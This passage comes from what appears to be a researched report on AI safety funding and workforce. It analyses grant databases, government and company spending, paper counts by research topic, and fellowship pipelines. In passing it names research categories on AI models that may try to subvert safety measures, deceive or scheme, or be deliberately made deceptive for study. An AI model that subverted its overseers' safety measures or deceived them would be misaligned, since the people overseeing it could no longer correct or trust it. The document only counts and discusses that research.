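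| Schmidt Sciences, mainly academic safety research | 10 | 2% |
| Other funders, purpose not broken down | 147 | 26% |

The second and third rows come from subtracting totals that Coefficient Giving and Manifund compiled in different ways, so they could be off by tens of millions of dollars. On these figures, 36 percent of the money has no published category. The other 64 percent has only a broad category, which doesn't separate research agendas such as interpretability and evaluations. Classifying any of the money by agenda would require reading the individual grants.

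Individual grant entries also often reveal little about what the money pays for. In Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list from the funder's grants database, five neighbouring entries from early 2025 total $6.4 million. They include general support for GovAI, advocacy by Global Shield, and prizes for a hackathon, all under the same label. The only entry that names a research topic is a $615,000 grant to the University of Illinois for cryptographic methods of auditing AI systems. Almost half the money is general support for GovAI, which it can spend as it thinks best.

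*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) tried to classify all of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants by topic, using the funder's database with policy grants removed and relying mostly on grant titles. Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants so far that year, and 68 percent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Grants for everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and the analysis projected a total of $11 million for 2024, more than 80 percent below 2022.

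The concentration looks less extreme in the full-year figures. Coefficient Giving later put its technical AI safety giving for 2024 at $46 million. If the two counts cover the same kinds of grant, it gave another $18 million after the analysis. If none of that went to evaluations, evaluations received 41 percent of the year's total, and grants for other topics fell by 56 percent. The true figures probably lie between these and the original ones.

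Most of the evaluation money also came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. A call can make one topic dominate a funder's grants for a year without committing the funder to that topic afterwards. In 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a call covering many research areas and more than tripled its technical giving, so each area's share could have changed completely.

Estimates of technical funding also depend on which grants are counted as technical. *New roles on my team*, a 2023 hiring notice from the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team, estimated that the funder had recommended about $25 million in technical grants the year before. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $62 million for the same year, even without evaluations. Its total is probably higher because it included training and other field-building among its non-policy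 grants.

The analyst worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them. The grant data cannot settle how useful evaluations are. Evaluations might be worth most of one funder's technical budget if their results lead governments or companies to act, or if other funders and companies already pay for the alternatives.

Newer databases cover more funders but have similar weaknesses. Manifund runs one called Trace, which by November 2026 tracked $3.5 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,900 grants. AI software assigns most of its subject tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Where a funder doesn't report its grants, Trace uses an estimate of the total. Trace itemises only 9 percent of the estimated money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Trace's estimate of the fund's 2026 giving is $25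 million, while Manifund's own table of funders lists $40 million.

The largest grants are not yet in the record. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving's two relevant funds listed $287 million in grants for the year, less than 30 percent of what it expected to give, and the grants to Resolution and Redwood were not among them. Anyone classifying the year's grants from the database alone would miss the most important ones. Once they appear, the result will depend heavily on how people label Resolution, because its grant is larger than Coefficient Giving's entire technical budget for the previous year.

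### Governments and companies

Philanthropic records leave out most public money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is one of the more transparent publicly funded programmes. Its first round of grants, announced in February 2026, went to 60 projects in eight countries from a fund of more than £27 million (roughly $35 million), according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project. The whole round is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

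A government institute runs the Alignment Project, but much of the project's money comes from other backers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Others include Amazon Web Services, public agencies in Canada and Australia, and two funders listed in Manifund's table, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Adding the Alignment Project to the philanthropic total would therefore count some money twice.

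OpenAI said it contributed because outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods did not scale. OpenAI also said its money would not affect how the institute chose projects. A pooled fund like this lets a company pay for research without picking the researchers, which makes it easier for them to reach conclusions the company dislikes.

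Governments also spend money on their own staff. In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, several times what the Alignment Project has given out. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Its next awards will be about $1.5 million each.

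AI companies probably spend a lot on safety research internally, but they don't publish figures that could be added to these totals. In 2023, the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture may have cost about $32 million a year (plausibly $19–54 million). That estimate comes from multiplying guesses about each team's size by typical salaries, then doubling the result to allow for other costs. It probably leaves out much of the computing power, which can be expensive.

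The present figure could be many times higher. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in March 2026 that some of the people he was trying to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. If these companies employed 200 safety researchers at a cost of $2 million each a year, they would spend $400 million, about as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving would then account for perhaps 42 percent of all spending, compared with 72 percent of philanthropy. The companies' money would be concentrated in another way, since each company decides what its own researchers work on.

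Companies sometimes donate computing power too. Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Manifund leaves this out of its table. Coefficient Giving has also started investing in AI and biosecurity companies. These investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, but they wouldn't appear in a list of grants. Coefficient Giving normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect.

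### When a large donor disappears

The FTX Future Fund began giving away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in February 2022. By August it had listed about $32 million in grants for AI safety, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2022 to technical work other than evaluations. The grants included $5 million for the research company Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine at Cornell University to work on the theory of alignment.

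FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund shut down. It may never have paid some of the grants on its list. Many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return the money as part of the bankruptcy process.

No single donor took the Future Fund's place. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, including money for a new programme called Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn supported. It directly funded some former Future Fund grantees, including AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology. AI Impacts received $250,000 from the Future Fund in 2022 and $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, but its grants for technical work other than evaluations were $19 million lower than in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would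 have made some of its 2023 grants anyway, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the lost funding was replaced.

Coefficient Giving's main donors are less likely to run out of money so suddenly. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that Good Ventures already held about $10 billion, separate from Moskovitz's remaining personal fortune of $11 billion. The foundation could keep making grants for years even if he lost that fortune. A change of mind is a more realistic danger than bankruptcy, because Good Ventures can stop funding a subject whenever it likes.

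Having more donors offers less protection if they all lose money at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, and many potential new donors work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, of which AI safety would get only a part. Stan pointed out that the forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on their valuations.

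According to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and it was worth an estimated $500 million that November. That is only about 2 percent of the $21 billion above, though a crash in AI shares would probably bring down other technology investments too. One person who commented on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is reassuring if falling share prices mean slower progress, but investors could lose confidence while the technology keeps improving, and researchers could then lose their funding when they need it most.

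### The case for and against a dominant funder

A large funder can afford specialists. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund each have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff. Specialists can learn things that applicants wouldn't put in writing, and can compare a new proposal with hundreds of others. A large funder can also move quickly on a scale that smaller funders can't match. The grant to Resolution was slightly larger than everything the other funders in the table gave in 2025.

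A funder that pays for most of a field is also well placed to notice when money should move from one part of it to another. Several smaller funders might each make sensible grants without seeing that together they had given one topic too much. Coefficient Giving says it has traditionally tried to make each extra dollar do about the same amount of good in any of its funds, which is the condition for an efficient allocation.

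Its chief executive now wants staff to spend less time on these comparisons. He wrote that many of its best grants went to organisations that did not exist until staff recruited a founder, and that these grants were far better than the marginal ones it was choosing between. This change makes sense if the largest losses come from projects nobody has started. But the funder will also spend less effort checking whether its existing money is well allocated, and no one else has enough information to check.

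The main drawback of relying on one funder is that its internal problems affect the whole field. In *New roles on my team*, the head of Open Philanthropy's technical team wrote that the team could easily double its grants, or more, if it had more staff. When she started making grants in late 2022, she was the only person there who focused mainly on technical research. Technical giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after what the chief executive called a slow start. He attributed the increase partly to a detailed call for proposals and partly to better AI systems, which had made experiments more useful. But if staff shortages held back good projects in the earlier years, researchers had few other funders to turn to.

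Mistakes of judgement can spread in the same way. Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds work suited to different possible futures. Its chief executive has warned against what he called the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. Despite these intentions, a researcher whose approach looks hopeless to the staff still has to find another funder.

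Grantees have their own reasons to want several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the technical research organisation FAR.AI names five main supporters and says that diverse funding helps it stay independent and survive changes in the funding environment. The announcement doesn't say how much each one gave, and an organisation with five funders can still be in serious trouble if it loses the one that supplies most of its money.

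Small funders sometimes find good projects before a large funder does. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal from Manifund, describes how four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Large funders can also make small early grants. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time. Both funders chose these examples to present themselves favorably, and neither says how many similar grants failed.

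## What counts of papers show about crowded and thin research areas

Grant records seldom show which research the money pays for, but a paper's topic is usually clear from its title and abstract. Several teams have sorted AI safety papers by topic and counted them. Most found many papers on interpretability and very few on certain other topics. Their estimates of the field's size differ much more, because each team had its own rules for which papers to count.

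### How researchers count papers

A team starts by choosing a corpus, the collection of papers it will sort. This is hard in AI safety because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and much of its work appears as preprints or forum posts. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared safety papers with papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They took the ethics papers from two conferences on that subject. For safety, they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 by 35 organisations and various individual researchers. They left out blog posts, and acknowledged that picking organisations by hand might have biased the selection. If such a list omits the main group working on a topic, the topic will look thinner than it is.

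A team counting papers also has to choose search terms. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. It kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including what an agent might do if it could modify its own code. Someone worried about misaligned AI would probably consider the smallest group the core of the field.

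Researchers usually use a language model for most of the sorting when there are tens of thousands of papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published by twelve conferences since 2020. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and a language model then removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442.

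In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences for possible safety and ethics papers. Another model then kept only those with safety or ethics as a main goal, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Silva avoided keywords because "alignment" can mean lining up images and "bias" can be a statistical term.

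These two studies cover many of the same conferences but define safety differently. Silva's definition covers research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller also include robustness and explanation methods for ordinary models. Both collections contain 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety. Silva's model put only 27 percent of these under safety, with 31 percent under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and 10 percent under ethics.

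The choice of model seems to matter much less than the choice of definition. When Silva had a different model repeat the first stage on a sample, the two models agreed about 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper, though they could be making the same mistakes.

### Growth at the main conferences

Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of all papers at the conferences surveyed rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, even as the conferences nearly tripled in size. Growth sped up between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580.

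Three topics account for 72 percent of the safety papers. Interpretability has 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and training models to behave as intended has 398. Scheming and deception have 14, tests for dangerous capabilities have 11, and biological risk has one. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks people cite when arguing publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. But Silva gave each paper only one main topic, so a paper on stopping attacks that extract bioweapons advice might count as red-teaming rather than biological risk. The corpus also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports.

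Changes in share can be misleading when the whole field is growing this fast. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency and goals, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Silva says it almost disappeared, but the number of papers rose from 6 to about 8. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers while growing from about 19 papers to more than 400.

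An area that doesn't grow while its field grows 38-fold could still be a sign of misallocation. In the earlier example of approaches A and B, the best split is 80/20 at any budget, so B should grow as fast as A. If agent foundations had about the right share in 2020 and its prospects haven't changed, its share is now far too small. But researchers may have changed their minds about its prospects or may publish their work on it elsewhere, and six is very few papers from which to judge the right share.

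### The Shallow Review's counts for 2025

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers a wider range of sources, including preprints and forum posts. It is the third in an annual series and was funded by Coefficient Giving. According to the review's *Methodology*, the reviewers gathered about 3,300 links from the year to 30 November 2025. They used a language model to help discard irrelevant links and suggest categories, and people then went through the rest by hand. The final review includes about 800 links, most of them under some 70 research agendas.

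| Agenda | What researchers do | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to see how they fail | 57 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to name | 44 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 34 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which computations a model's parts perform | 33 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert safety measures | 22 |
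| Debate | Have AI systems argue with each other to expose false claims | 6 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Produce outputs with quantitative guarantees that they meet a safety specification | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 4 |
| Scientist AI | Build powerful models of the world that don't act as agents | 2 |

Red-teaming has more than nine times as many outputs as debate and more than 28 times as many as Scientist AI. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and don't claim to have found everything. They say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that researchers can already write papers about. They also warn that a paper's or researcher's absence isn't strong evidence that the work is irrelevant.

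The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers estimate that the field is growing by around 20 percent a year, so an equally thorough search would have found about 360 links in 2025. Most of the increase must therefore come from a more thorough search, and an agenda with twice as many listed outputs as in the last review may not have grown at all.

Some entries also contained errors. One covered a programme that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, and listed three outputs by the company AE Studio. A reader involved in that work commented that a language model seemed to have invented all three titles, although the links were correct. The entry also cited a critique that apparently didn't exist. The reviewers had given language models only simple tasks and checked the results. The reader couldn't tell how many other entries had the same problem.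 One wrong item changes the count by a third in an entry with three outputs, and by less than 2% in an entry with 57.

### What companies publish

Funders who don't know what AI companies are working on may pay for the same research. To help prevent this, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them into 11 categories.

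Thirty-one papers were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness, and 9 about evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them, and two of those categories, control and multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting with each other), had none.

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether the companies had any reason to fill the gaps. They considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful.

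Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue three of the thin areas: multi-agent safety, model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them) and safety by design, which includes systems with formal proofs of how they will behave. The case for outside funding is stronger here than it would be from a low paper count alone, because there is also a reason to think companies will leave these gaps open. It still rests on the team's judgement about what companies want, and the team didn't assess how promising each area was.

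Their count also shows that results can depend heavily on where a team looks. A Google DeepMind researcher who checked the data said it missed about half of the company's interpretability papers from the period. Delaney and colleagues replied that the missing papers had none of their search terms in the title and no link on the company's website. They had counted some of Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website called them papers, but they didn't count similar posts by Google DeepMind. An early version of the study also left out relevant papers because of a coding error. The figures above come from the corrected version, which may include some of the papers the researcher reported missing.

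Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five companies and six American universities. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research, a category that included work on the effects of products already in use. They split credit for joint papers by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

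The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, and left most research on ethics and bias to the universities. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 compared with 8). Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have the best data on how people use their products but little incentive to publicise harm.

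The small percentages partly reflect the search terms. To count as research on behavioural risks, a paper had to use words such as "sycophancy", "persuasion" or "addictive" in its title or abstract. A study of people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot could easily use none of them.

Citation counts are even less stable. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI's papers with 17,709 citations, but their data seem to leave out one OpenAI paper that has about 13,000 by itself.

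### Attack and defence

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that AI security researchers focus too much on attacking AI systems relative to defending them. The evidence comes mainly from the bibliographies of 16 review articles, which cite 644 different papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

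The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varies a lot by place of publication. Security conferences and journals published about twice as many papers on attacks as on defences, while AI conferences and journals published close to equal numbers. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, published slightly more on defences.

The ratio of attack to defence papers also depends on which reviews Zhang chose. A review of one type of attack cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of defensive methods mostly cited defences. The labels are debatable too. Zhang classed ways of evading facial recognition as attacks, but someone trying to avoid surveillance would call them defences.

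Zhang explains that defences may be harder to publish because an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Companies also have good reason to keep their defences secret. Defence papers could therefore be scarce even if there is no shortage of people working on defence. If a defence paper took 50 percent more work than an attack paper, the 518 defence papers would have taken about 20 percent more work in total than the 644 attack papers.

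Zhang considers the objection that a field needs more research on attacks while it is still learning what the threats are, and doesn't say that there should be equal numbers of attack and defence papers. The argument about incentives is more persuasive than the ratio. If an attack is easier to publish than an equally valuable defence, ambitious researchers will tend to choose attacks, as in the models of scientific credit.

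### Collaboration between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller also looked at who works with whom. They classed 2,874 of the 6,442 papers they studied as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Five percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the connections between the safety and ethics communities.

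Roytburg and Miller say most of these collaborations are between people who work only on safety or only on ethics. But 51 percent of authors in this network had worked on both, so the separation may be less complete than they suggest.

This division could lead to duplicated work if the two communities study the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and warned that one community may rediscover ideas the other already has. But neither study identified any duplicated papers. Researchers can also use each other's work without writing papers together. Citations would be a more direct sign of that, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use them because people cite papers for many reasons.

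### From few papers to neglect

Three of these counts can be compared directly on a few topics. The last column counts entries in the 2025 Shallow Review, excluding its general lists of company work, which leaves 772 outputs.

| Topic | Delaney and colleagues, companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Silva, conferences, 2020–2025 | Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
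| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) | 202 (26%) |
| Red-teaming | no such category | 422 (19%) | 57 (7%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 (0.9%) | 24 (3%) |
| Control | 0 | 2 (0.1%) | 22 (3%) |

Interpretability makes up between a quarter and about a third of every count. Control's share varies much more, from zero to 3 percent. Some of this variation may reflect real growth, since the counts cover different periods, but the conference count runs to the end of 2025 and still includes only two control papers. The counts are therefore fairly reliable for identifying large areas, but much less so for identifying the small ones that anyone looking for neglected work needs to know about.

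Even an accurate count of papers can be a poor guide to how many people work on a topic. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates staff in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. Its *Sparse Coding* entry gives an estimate of 50 to 100 for that agenda, which had 44 outputs. The review also estimates that more than 500 people, most of them in the companies' training teams, work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve what it produces. The two entries with that name list only 18 outputs.

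Sparse coding has more than twice as many listed outputs as iterative alignment, but iterative alignment has at least five times as many people. Sparse coding produces at least 12 times as many listed outputs per person. Both staffing figures are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to remove the difference.

Papers are also easier to produce on some topics than on others. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as a model's score on a benchmark. A researcher who can run such a test in an afternoon will probably publish more often than one trying to prove a theorem.

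Other work never becomes public. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing a defence can help attackers get round it, and publishing a technique that makes models more useful can help competitors. Sometimes nobody wants to take the time to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company had become more secretive. The number of papers in an area could therefore fall while a company was moving more people into it.

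An area may also be thin because the people who know it best think it won't work. Scientist AI's two outputs could mean that researchers have overlooked it, that they doubt it or that it is too new to have produced much. Asking experts can help separate these explanations, though experts may have the same blind spots as the rest of the field. A large count is just as ambiguous. The 44 outputs on sparse coding, for example, could be any mixture of duplication, replication and independent attempts.

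Finally, the size of an area depends on where reviewers draw its boundaries. Red-teaming is the biggest agenda in the 2025 Shallow Review only because the review divides interpretability into 14 entries. Merging some of those entries would put interpretability first.

| How the entries are grouped | Largest area | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers listed them | Red-teaming | 57 |
| Sparse coding and reverse engineering merged | These two together | 77 |
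| All 14 interpretability entries merged | Interpretability | 202 |
| Every entry merged into the review's broad sections | Methods that don't look inside the model | 222 |

The merged totals may count some papers twice because the reviewers could list a paper under more than one agenda. The reviewers also changed their categories from the previous year and say they will need to adapt them again.

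Merging research areas can also make a thin one disappear. Debate has only six outputs, but it is one of several ways to use AI systems to supervise or improve other AI systems. Adding weak-to-strong generalisation, supervising AIs that improve other AIs, and using existing models to align later ones brings the total to 30. Debate may not be neglected if these other methods could catch the same false claims, but if only debate could catch them, the other 24 outputs are no substitute for work on debate.

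## Where AI safety researchers work and how they are recruited

A few people have tried to count AI safety researchers rather than their papers. Their counts show roughly who employs these researchers, and the training programmes' own lists help explain how newcomers end up on some topics and not others.

### How many people there are

In 2025 the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. One analyst estimated all four figures, searching for organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then guessed each one's headcount from its team page, publications and LinkedIn.

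Some of the list's guesses were poor. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs did relevant work. The list also leaves out people who study AI safety at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety.

The analyst estimated that technical staff had grown by 21 percent a year since 2010. This is probably too low, because the calculation uses each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since it began, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The count doubled from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26 percent a year, but partly because the later count included organisations that the earlier one had missed.

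The training programme MATS commissioned a new count in spring 2026. The contractor who gathered the data expected MATS to publish the results later that year, according to the contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026). The contractor found that people with posts at several organisations were easy to count twice. Some organisations also spend only part of their effort on AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, devotes an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its funding and effort to AI risk. If technical staff grew by another 21 percent, there were about 730 in 2026. The real number could be well above 730, because philanthropic funding was growing much faster than 21 percent.

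### Academics outside the count

Gavin Leech's case that the field is less neglected than it looks depends on how much academics in neighbouring subjects add to it, which he tried to estimate in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then asked four questions:

- What share of their work makes AI systems more capable?
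- How much of that work also makes present-day systems safer?
- What share of their work is directly about the safety of present-day systems?
- How much safety work on present-day systems will also help with far more advanced ones?

Leech then treated academic work as 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI.

Suppose there are 90,000 academics, with 80 percent of their work on capabilities and 5 percent directly on safety. If a twentieth of the capabilities work also improves safety, the equivalent of 8,100 people are making present-day systems safer. The result depends on the last question.

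| Share of present-day safety work that helps with advanced AI | Academics doing relevant work | Equivalent after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 16 |
| 10% | 810 | 162 |
| 40% | 3,240 | 648 |

Academics contribute very little in the first row, but in the last row they contribute more than all 600 people on the 2025 technical list. Leech thought the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the explicit field's, but he had little confidence in the specific numbers.

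Leech's critics thought an 80 percent discount was too small. One argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else will seldom solve its core problems. This critic credited the explicit field with about 70 percent of the useful work, which for a field of 600 would make academics' contribution equal to that of about 260 more people. Another pointed out that nobody considers animal welfare less neglected because universities employ so many people to study animals.

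If returns are logarithmic, doubling the size of the field halves the value of one more researcher. Leech still considered AI safety highly neglected, since the world spends so much more on making AI capable. But his argument matters more for comparisons within the field, because academics aren't spread evenly across topics. He called transparency research, which overlaps with interpretability, "a huge academic fad", while Silva's survey included only two papers on control. Including academics would make interpretability look even more crowded relative to control.

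### Employers and cities

The 2025 list doesn't group organisations by type of employer, but their names are enough to group them roughly. The table leaves out closed organisations and one duplicate entry.

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers | 340 | 55% |
| Universities | 135 | 22% |
| Large AI companies | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |

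The company figure is the least reliable. It consists of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, and several readers found these numbers surprisingly low. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Olson's rough estimate was 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI.

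Putting Olson's figure into the table raises the companies' share from 15 to 42 percent. The two counts probably measure different things. The 2025 list aims to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, while Mentat complains that Olson's category has no clear definition. The 2025 Shallow Review's estimate of more than 500 people in iterative alignment, most of them on companies' training teams, would raise the share further. Companies may employ anywhere from a seventh to about half of technical safety researchers, depending on whether the count includes people who work on making chatbots behave better.

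Olson complained mainly that even this number is tiny. The 373 people make up about 3.4 percent of the four companies' staff. That share is some evidence of the companies' priorities, but not of whether a safety researcher would do more good inside a company or outside it.

There is less data on cities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, describes a field clustered in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Living close together helps researchers share information, which should reduce accidental duplication. It could also lead them all to the same mistaken opinion, and the article warns that a few ideas can come to dominate. Governance jobs are concentrated mainly in Washington and Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a security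 clearance.

It is hard to tell from any of these counts how many people work on AI safety in China. Only one university group on the 2025 technical list is Chinese, and a reader pointed out that many others were missing. The non-technical list gives the China AI Safety and Development Association 10 FTEs, but the contractor who worked on the MATS count describes it as a network with no staff.

### From course to job

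Newcomers often start with an introductory course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, or a university discussion group. They then do a first research project under a mentor, perhaps through SPAR or AI Safety Camp. The most competitive applicants go on to full-time fellowships such as MATS or Anthropic's Fellows Program, and from there to a job. Most of these programmes don't require a PhD or earlier publications, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), although many accept applications only once or twice a year.

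Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes one of the better-funded programmes. Fellows spend four months on a project with an Anthropic mentor. Those in the United States receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 each over the four months. Anthropic says that more than 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers or other public technical work.

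Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. Reviewers can't spend long on each of thousands of applications, so luck must play a part in who is chosen. Even so, research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed a year earlier.

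Some of those graduates are counted more than once. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay traced 647 alumni of nine advanced fellowships and found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other. About 11 percent had done another afterwards, ranging from none at two of the smallest programmes to 20 percent at ERA, with MATS at 7 percent. Clay thought this didn't seem very efficient. A second fellowship might teach someone a great deal, but it might also be a way to wait for a job.

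MATS reports that 80 percent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 percent founded organisations in the field. MATS picks applicants who would have had good prospects anyway, so measuring the programme's effect would require also following applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Jobs are scarce for junior researchers partly because few senior ones can supervise them. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. The interviewees reported that employers had money for more staff but couldn't train them, so they hired people who needed little supervision. Employers gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. This makes a fellowship valuable as a long job interview, but it also favours people already in the network. Alex Altair, who was recruiting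 for the research group Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew.

The evaluation group METR has had a similar problem. Its chief executive said in 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A field can therefore have too many trainees and still have too few researchers. Another introductory course would do little for METR, while an experienced scientist from another field might help both METR and the trainees. Some newer programmes look for such people, including a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders, both listed on Larkin's map.

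### How mentors pass on their topics

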